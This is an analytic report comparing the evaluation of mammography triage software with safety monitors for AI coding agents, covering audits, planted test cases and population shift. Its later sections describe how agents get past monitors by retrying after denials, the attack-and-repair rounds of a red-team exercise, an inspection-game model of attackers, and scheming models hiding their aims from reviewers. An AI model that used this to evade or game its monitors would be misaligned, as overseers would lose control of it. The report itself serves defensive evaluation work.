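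*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* reports a large saving from the corrected-grader approach on a different problem. Its method tells a developer when to stop testing a coding agent, by putting an upper limit on the chance that the next session will contain a kind of failure that testing hasn't yet revealed. The evaluator checks a random tenth of the sessions and multiplies each correction by ten. With a limit of 0.1, the results were:

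| Method | Ground-truth labels | Sessions tested |
|---|---|---|
| Label every session correctly | 3,045 | 3,045 |
| Cheap grader with random checks | 896 | 8,943 |
| Cheap grader with checks where it is unsure | 3,297 | 6,291 |

Random checks saved about 70% of the labels but needed nearly three times as many sessions. Checking the uncertain sessions saved no labels. The ground-truth labels came from a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rather than people, so they include any mistakes that model made.

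The method also solves a much easier problem than a monitor's evaluator faces. About 15% of the test sessions contained a failure, and a limit of 0.1 is some 90,000 times looser than a limit of 11 misses in 10 million. A developer can check the result after every session and stop as soon as the limit is low enough, which would invalidate an ordinary confidence interval. But the method doesn't weigh failures by severity, and no sample can put an upper limit on expected harm if a failure too rare to appear in it could do unlimited damage.

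### Dividing labels between flagged and cleared cases

Estimating sensitivity also requires the number of confirmed detections, so somebody has to check flagged cases too, which can be a lot of work. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms from several agent monitors were false. The monitors' scores hardly separated false alarms from real ones.

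They trained a model to put likely false alarms first in the review queue, using 40 cleared runs that somebody had verified as safe and a set of unlabelled alarms. The monitor cleared the verified runs but flagged the false alarms, so the two kinds of safe run may look quite different. To adjust for this, their method shifts the verified runs towards the boundary between cleared and flagged runs. Of the first 27 alarms reviewed, out of 510, about 23 were false. With the same number of reviews, the best existing method found 17 false alarms, and ranking by the monitors' own scores found 12.

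This lets reviewers dismiss many false alarms quickly, but a highly ranked alarm may still be real, and the method provides no information about misses. An evaluator also can't treat the first alarms in the queue as typical when estimating how many of the rest are real.

A pilot audit can show where further labels would be most useful. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) applies this to a language model's labels on LinkedIn records, which researchers then used in a statistical analysis. A pilot of 350 records found 62 misses and 8 false positives. Misses accounted for an estimated 91% of the resulting bias, with a 90% interval from 58% to 99%, so the next labels should go to unflagged records. Adding a rule about location to the model's labels reduced that share to 51%, and the paper then recommended splitting the next labels between flagged and unflagged records.

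A pilot can also be too small to show how the labels should be allocated. In a synthetic test where misses caused only 12% of the bias, a pilot of 400 gave an estimate of 45%, which favored splitting the labels between flagged and cleared records. A pilot of 1,500 gave an estimate of 21%, which correctly favored using them on flagged records. With an agent monitor, a pilot of a few hundred cleared actions would almost certainly contain no misses, and an evaluator might wrongly conclude that cleared actions need no further auditing.

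### Planted cases

Airports have few real cases to measure screeners on, so they create test cases. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices. According to GAO, the US government's audit office, American airports use both this method and role players who carry prohibited items through checkpoints.

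Planted cases make sensitivity cheap to measure, since the tester knows the truth in advance:

1. Plant a number of dangerous cases in ordinary traffic and count how many the monitor catches. The share caught is the estimated sensitivity, S.
2. If the monitor has D confirmed detections of real cases, estimate the real misses as D × (1 − S) / S.

If a monitor catches 270 of 300 planted actions, its estimated sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% interval from 86% to 93%. If the monitor has detected 100 real actions, that sensitivity implies it missed about 11 others. A random audit would need over two million labels to support a similar claim. With AI agents, the test system has to intercept any planted command that the monitor clears, or the command will run.

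The saving depends on the planted cases being as hard to catch as the real ones. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of the kinds of dangerous action that were planted, but half of all real dangerous actions are of a kind nobody thought to plant, and it catches only 30% of those. Its true sensitivity is then 60%, and 100 detections imply about 67 misses instead of 11. Published catch rates for Claude Code's auto mode vary at least this much. It caught 94.3% of synthetic data leaks, 83% of real dangerous actions and 19% of the unsafe actions in Ji and colleagues' test.

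In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) tested whether planted images measure what airports want to know, using about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Provided the images weren't too easy, about 100 per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in screeners' scores reflected real differences in skill. By the formula they used, it would take about 390 images per screener to reach 0.9, which they consider ideal when a score has consequences for somebody's job.

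Screeners who noticed more planted images also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. This held even though screeners in an earlier study had judged about a third of such images unrealistic. Planted images can therefore be used to distinguish better screeners from worse ones, but a screener who notices 90% of planted guns may not notice 90% of real ones. Planting also makes threats more common, at 2.9% of bags in this study, and people tend to notice more threats when threats are common.

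### Comparing monitors takes fewer labels than certifying one

A developer choosing between two monitors needs labels only for the actions on which they disagree. If they disagree on 4,000 of the 10 million actions, labeling those 4,000 is enough to calculate the difference in expected utility exactly, and labeling a random sample of them may be enough to show which monitor is better.

The same comparison applies to changing a monitor's threshold. Suppose a stricter setting would also flag the 100,000 actions closest to the threshold. With a relative utility of 200, flagging them is worthwhile only if more than one in 201, or about 0.5%, is dangerous. In the earlier example, 90 of them were, or 0.09%. A random sample of 3,000 from this group would typically contain about three dangerous actions, giving a 95% interval with an upper end of 0.29%. Since this is below 0.5%, the developer could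 safely leave the threshold alone. A random sample of 3,000 from all 10 million cleared actions would provide almost no information about the monitor's sensitivity.

To certify a monitor, a developer must put an upper limit on the number of dangerous actions it clears, including those that every available monitor would clear. Comparing monitors doesn't provide that limit. The developer has to run a very large random audit, accept planted cases as a substitute for real ones, or make a weaker claim, such as that fewer than one cleared action in 1,000 is dangerous.

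A certificate is also harder to reuse. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari require the auditor to fix both the classifier and the audit rule before looking at any labels. If a developer adjusts the monitor to catch misses found in the audit, the same sample can't certify the new version, which will look better on those actions than on others. Comparing the new version with the old one requires labels only where the two disagree, but those labels should also come from actions the developer didn't use to make the adjustment.

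## Does a score computed on past cases hold once the classifier is in use?

When researchers test a classifier on old mammograms, the radiologists' decisions, the patients and the cancer rate are fixed, but any of them can change once the classifier is used in a clinic. With AI agents, the people and models being monitored can also respond to the monitor.

### Why radiologists might read differently

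When software clears the least suspicious images, cancer becomes more common among the rest. In the Córdoba trial, at least one of the two strategies found cancer in 0.8% of all examinations and in 2.1% of those the software passed to radiologists.

A radiologist who knows this has reason to call women back more readily:

1. Calling a woman back is worthwhile if her odds of cancer are above 1 / U, where U is the relative utility.
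2. Her odds are L / Q. Here Q is the number of healthy women per woman with cancer among the images being read, and L is how many times more common such an image is in women with cancer than in healthy women.
3. L therefore has to exceed Q / U.

In Córdoba, Q fell from about 123 to 46, so an image 2.7 times less suspicious could still justify a callback. Lowering the threshold by that full factor is correct only if the radiologist's evidence is independent of the software's. If both respond to the same features, the software has already used part of what the radiologist sees, and the threshold should fall by less.

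Experiments confirm that people's thresholds depend on how common the target is. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe repeated the comparison with radiologists in 2013. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work, where the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 images in a session where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers.

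Later work by Wolfe's group attributed the effect to a change of threshold, with no change in the ability to tell targets from other objects. In a 2003 laboratory study that fits this explanation, David Gur and colleagues varied the share of abnormal chest images from 2% to 28% and found no significant change in the area under the readers' ROC curve. This matters because a simulated utility score is a lower bound only if readers keep the same curve and move along it in a useful direction. However, the experiments changed prevalence far more than clearing does. Prevalence differed fiftyfold for Wolfe's volunteers and less than threefold for the Córdoba radiologists.

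### Córdoba reversed the replay's result

The Córdoba team read every examination both ways, so we can compare the live result with what a replay would have predicted. Ordinary double reading found 198 cancers, and the software had cleared 11 of them, so a replay would have predicted 187 for the new workflow. We calculated the false-alarm counts below from the published callback figures. Each strategy's sensitivity is its share of the 252 cancers found by at least one of the two.

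| | Ordinary double reading | Replay of those readings | Live workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 198 | 187 | 228 |
| False alarms | about 1,303 | 1,303 or fewer | about 1,495 |
| Sensitivity | 78.6% | 74.2% | 90.5% |
| Specificity | 95.8% | 95.8% or higher | 95.2% |

Sensitivity rose and specificity fell, which the subset proof shows can't happen if readers don't change how they read. The radiologists in the new workflow found 54 cancers that ordinary reading had missed and dismissed 13 that it had caught.

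The live workflow scored clearly better on utility. It found 30 more cancers and raised about 192 more false alarms, or 6.4 per additional cancer, so its utility was higher even at the lowest relative utility inferred from Dutch radiologists. A replay could easily have led to the opposite conclusion, because at a relative utility of 111 the software would have had to avoid 1,221 of the 1,303 false alarms to make up for the 11 lost cancers.

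The results of the non-inferiority tests were less favourable. The trial allowed a relative change of 5%, but callbacks rose by 14.8%. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the callback rate achieved non-inferiority, while OncoDaily reports that it did not. Only OncoDaily's report is consistent with the 5% margin.

The trial can't show how much of the gain came from clearing images, because the radiologists also had the software's help with the images they read, which ordinary readers lacked. A clinic could give its radiologists that help and still have them read every examination. By the trial's counts, reading the 19,917 cleared examinations twice would take 39,834 readings and find up to 11 missed cancers. At a minute per reading, that is about 60 hours for each cancer, before counting the extra false alarms.

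The ordinary readers also saw every woman's images, so both strategies had missed any cancer that appeared between screening rounds. Such cancers would lower both sensitivities without affecting the comparison.

### Trials that kept a human reader

The Swedish trial of about 105,900 women gives better evidence on missed cancers because it assigned women at random to one workflow or the other. HealthDay (2026) reports that interval cancers appeared over the following two years in 1.55 per 1,000 women in the software group and 1.76 in the other group. If the groups were equal in size, that is about 82 women compared with 93, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Estimates reported by ecancer suggest that radiologists could have spotted 20–30% of interval cancers on the previous mammogram. If so, even perfect reading would have prevented only about 19 to 28 of the 93.

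The Swedish software group also had a 29% higher detection rate, with 44% less reading. One radiologist still read each low-risk image, so the trial can't show what happens when nobody looks. But its data could show how software changes the way radiologists read. Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, told AuntMinnie in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that her team is running the same software on the control group's images. The team can then check whether, on images with similar scores, radiologists using software raise fewer false alarms on low-risk images and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones than the control group's radiologists.

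Most triage studies predict fewer callbacks. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* modelled a workflow in which software replaced one of the two readings for images it judged negative. The modelled workflow reduced callbacks by 12.2% with no loss of detected cancers. When the same study used software live as an additional reader, callbacks rose by 11.3%. Roy and colleagues found that triage reduced callbacks by an average of 11% across published studies, but for software acting as an independent reader, the change ranged from a 20% fall to a 90% rise. To predict callbacks, an evaluator therefore needs to know who sees the software's results and who settles disagreements, as well as how accurate the software is.

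### A different population can have different errors

The software may perform differently on other patients, even if radiologists read as before. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) pooled 14 studies of software reading mammograms without a radiologist. The average area under the ROC curve was 0.890, but they would expect a value between 0.731 and 0.960 in a new screening programme. Neither publication year nor how researchers selected the images explained the spread. They conclude that each programme has to validate the software locally, and that the evidence doesn't yet support replacing the radiologist.

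Changing the imaging machine may alone change the error rate. The Córdoba software cleared about 10,760 ordinary digital mammograms and 9,150 tomosynthesis examinations, which build up a three-dimensional picture of the breast. Nine of the 11 cancers it cleared were in tomosynthesis examinations. The known misses were therefore roughly 9.8 per 10,000 cleared tomosynthesis examinations, compared with 1.9 per 10,000 cleared ordinary mammograms. A clinic that switched from ordinary mammograms to tomosynthesis and kept using the old score could underestimate its misses by a factor of about five, although a ratio based on 11 cancers is imprecise.

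Chest X-rays show a larger difference. Vasilev and colleagues found only two prospective studies of software that sorts X-rays autonomously, one in Russian preventive screening and the other in a Singapore hospital:

| | Russian screening | Singapore hospital |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 575,549 | 20,944 |
| Share cleared | 54.8% | 28.6% |
| Abnormal images among those cleared | 290 (0.09%) | 299 (5.0%) |
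| Reported sensitivity | 99.9% | 97.6% |
| Reported specificity | 100% | 69.1% |

An image that the Singapore software cleared was about 54 times as likely to be abnormal. Much of this difference is due to the patients, since about 61% of all the Singapore X-rays were abnormal.

The Russian sensitivity also looks too high. Vasilev's study counts 45% of its images as truly abnormal, although the review puts the usual share in chest radiography at 1–20%. It also reports no false alarms. Both figures would make sense if the researchers had treated every flagged image as abnormal. The same 290 misses would give a sensitivity of about 99% if 5% of the images were really abnormal, and about 95% if 1% were.

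### What regulators allow

In September 2026, Vara's software became the first in the world to receive European certification to clear breast screening cases without a radiologist, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. The software is in Class IIb, the second-highest of the European Union's four risk classes for medical devices. At least one radiologist must still read every examination that it doesn't classify as clearly normal. European guidelines recommend two readers for every mammogram, so a programme that adopts the product has to depart from that recommendation.

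Vara also monitors the software after installation. AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage* describes a system that sets each clinic's threshold and tracks daily performance and changes in X-ray equipment. Such tracking could quickly show if a new machine doubled the share of images cleared. Missed cancers would take much longer to detect, because a woman whose cancer is missed may have no symptoms for a year or more.

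In Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, the Córdoba researchers call for similar safeguards: continuous monitoring of the software's performance and automatic checks on image quality. A radiologist would normally notice a badly positioned breast, but nobody sees the images that the software clears.

In the United States, one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, so if a classifier clears it, no radiologist reads it. Mastrianni and colleagues note that trials are easier in countries with double reading, where one reader can remain. The FDA has kept its rules for radiology software fairly tight. AuntMinnie's *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software* reports that an older category, for software that marks suspicious areas, excludes devices meant to replace a qualified radiologist's review. In April 2026 the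 agency rejected a petition to exempt four types of device from 510(k) review, which requires a manufacturer to show that a new product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* quotes the agency's reasoning that one clearance may not show a manufacturer is competent to develop later devices.

The FDA encourages some software that takes over more of the radiologist's work. In November 2026 it gave Breakthrough status to a product that drafts radiology reports, as its maker announced in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). That status speeds up review but doesn't authorise sale, and drafting a report is different from clearing a case without human review.

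### When an agent's work changes

A monitor's traffic can change faster than a clinic's patients. Anthropic's published error rates for auto mode come from Claude Code, as the company noted in October 2026 when it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps. People who use the other apps may want different things done, and different actions may be dangerous there.

Developers need to measure different quantities again depending on what has changed:

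| Change | What it can alter | What to measure again |
|---|---|---|
| A new agent model | How often dangerous actions occur, and which kinds | Detection rate, and sensitivity for each kind |
| New tasks or customers | How many harmless actions look risky, and how much damage a miss does | False-positive rate and relative utility |
| Users' permission settings | Which actions reach the monitor, and what would happen without it | Share of actions never reviewed, and the comparison workflow |
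| A new version of the monitor | Which actions it blocks | Both error rates, on the same actions as the old version |

Suppose a monitor has a lenient setting that catches 80% of dangerous actions and blocks 0.5% of harmless ones, and a strict setting that catches 95% and blocks 2%. The strict setting raises sensitivity by 15 percentage points and the false alarm rate by 1.5 points, so it is better if the relative utility is above 0.1 × Q, where Q is now the number of harmless actions per dangerous one. At a relative utility of 2,000, the developer should use the strict setting if more than about one action in 20,000 is dangerous.

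If a new agent model reduces dangerous actions from one in 10,000 to one in 50,000, the developer should therefore switch to the lenient setting, provided nothing else has changed. But the dangerous actions that remain may be the subtle ones. Both settings would then catch a smaller share of them, and the gap between the settings might no longer be 15 points. Ji and colleagues' stress test of auto mode shows how far sensitivity can fall on a different mix of actions.

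The alternative that the monitor is compared with changes too. In June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had set rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. A June comparison of auto mode with manual approval would soon have been out of date, because manual approval was covering fewer and fewer commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and for those sessions the relevant comparison is with no monitor.

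### Users and agents respond to the monitor

Users may delegate more when they trust a monitor, whereas a tumour doesn't grow differently because a clinic has changed its threshold. Anthropic promotes auto mode partly because it lets an agent work for hours without interruption, and reports that people who adopted it on business plans ship about 25% more pull requests, or proposed code changes. Part of that difference may be because busier programmers are more likely to adopt auto mode. If the number of actions rose by 25%, harm per action would have to fall by more than 20% to reduce total harm. The utility score is an average per action, so a 10% fall in harm per action would improve it even though total harm had risen. The score also leaves out the value of the extra work.

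Agents also respond to being blocked, by trying again. Trębacz and colleagues report that after a denial, Codex finds an acceptable way to continue in more than half of cases. OpenAI wants this, but retrying means that the miss rate for one action may understate the miss rate for a whole task. Suppose a monitor misses 17% of dangerous actions and judges each attempt independently. An agent that made up to three attempts at a dangerous action would succeed 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³). If the monitor gave the same verdict on every attempt, the figure would stay at 17%.

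Limits on repeated attempts, such as Claude Code's return to manual approval, reduce this problem. OpenAI stops a run after repeated denials, partly to discourage the agent from gaming the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues explain that training an agent to complete tasks creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle, so they have a separate model with a narrower job decide what to approve.

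### An inspection game

An attacker who chooses when to act is a harder problem. Game theorists have studied it since the early 1960s, when Melvin Dresher at the RAND Corporation analysed inspections under arms-control agreements. In an inspection game, one side decides how closely to check and the other decides whether to break the rules, and each side's best choice depends on the other's.

Take the monitor with two settings again. In each period the agent performs 10,000 harmless actions, and an attacker may attempt one harmful action. The strict setting raises 200 false alarms and the lenient one 50. A successful attack is as bad as 2,000 false alarms. The attacker gains 10 points from a success, loses 1 if the monitor catches the attempt, and gets 0 by staying away. Each cell gives the developer's average result in false alarms, then the attacker's in points:

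| | Attacker attempts | Attacker stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | −300, −0.45 | −200, 0 |
| Lenient | −450, +1.2 | −50, 0 |

Suppose the developer has been using the strict setting. Attacks aren't worth attempting, so the attacker stays away and the records contain no attacks. An evaluator who puts a prevalence of zero into the utility formula finds that the lenient setting avoids 150 false alarms per period, and recommends it. Once the developer switches, attacks are worth attempting, the attacker returns, and the developer's average loss rises from 200 to 450.

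The arithmetic was correct for the recorded prevalence. But the attacks were absent because of the strict setting, so the evaluator needed to score each setting at the prevalence that setting would produce. Scored that way, the strict setting gets −200 and the lenient one gets −450.

If each side keeps responding to the other, their choices cycle. Strict checking drives the attacker away, the developer then prefers lenient checking because there are no attacks, and lenient checking brings the attacker back. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random. The developer uses the strict setting about 73% of the time, which makes the attacker indifferent between attempting an attack and staying away. The attacker attempts one in half of the periods, which makes the developer indifferent between the two settings. The developer's average loss is then 250.

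In this equilibrium, how often the attacker makes an attempt depends only on the developer's payoffs. If the attacker lost 2 points when caught instead of 1, the developer could do less checking, because it would need the strict setting only 22% of the time, but the attacker would still make an attempt in half of the periods.

The developer can do better by committing to a policy in advance. Always using the strict setting costs 200. Using it at random slightly more than 73% of the time is just enough to make attempts unprofitable, so the attacker stays away, and the average cost falls to about 160. This works only if the attacker believes the policy and can't tell which setting is active. The developer must also keep using the strict setting this often through a long period with no attacks, even though using it less will always look better in a calculation based on recent prevalence.

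Anthropic has made a commitment of this kind for one category. It designed auto mode's classifier never to approve data exfiltration, such as sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

Most dangerous actions by coding agents are probably mistakes, like the attempt to delete shared branches during a clean-up, rather than deliberate attacks. It is reasonable to assume that the prevalence of mistakes stays fixed until the model or its tasks change. An evaluator can score mistakes and attacks separately, using measured prevalence for mistakes and testing each threshold against attackers who know about it.

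### One round of attack and repair

Anthropic's work with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, is a small example of adaptation. In a two-week pilot, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Its three datasets covered broad failures, data exfiltration and safety-related threats. Apollo then gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks and recommendations. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting, such as whether a code repository was public.

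Apollo tested the new version on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The separate set makes it unlikely that the classifier had merely learned to recognise the attacks Apollo shared. But the 7% also includes the shared attacks, on which we expect the new version to do especially well. If the old version had missed 12% of the separate set, the two changes would leave a miss rate of nearly 8% on that set. Anthropic doesn't report how the new version changed the rate of false alarms, so we can't convert the improvement into utility.

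The test also covers only one round of attack and repair. Apollo found weaknesses, Anthropic repaired them, and Apollo checked the repair with attacks that it had not designed against the repaired version. A persistent attacker could go on to design attacks against that version. The Trajectory Labs comparison has the same limit, because it used attacks optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. All of those attacks failed against auto mode, which is good evidence about attacks prepared for a different target, but an attacker who could practise against the current product might do better.

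Scheming models, which deliberately hide their aims from the people overseeing them, could be the hardest to score. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating Auto-review as protection against scheming. The reviewer judges individual requests as they arrive, and a model that conceals its intentions may make only requests that look acceptable. Sensitivity measured on past cases would then be a poor guide, because the agents in those cases weren't trying to avoid detection. OpenAI recommends additional safeguards, including monitoring the model's written reasoning. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.
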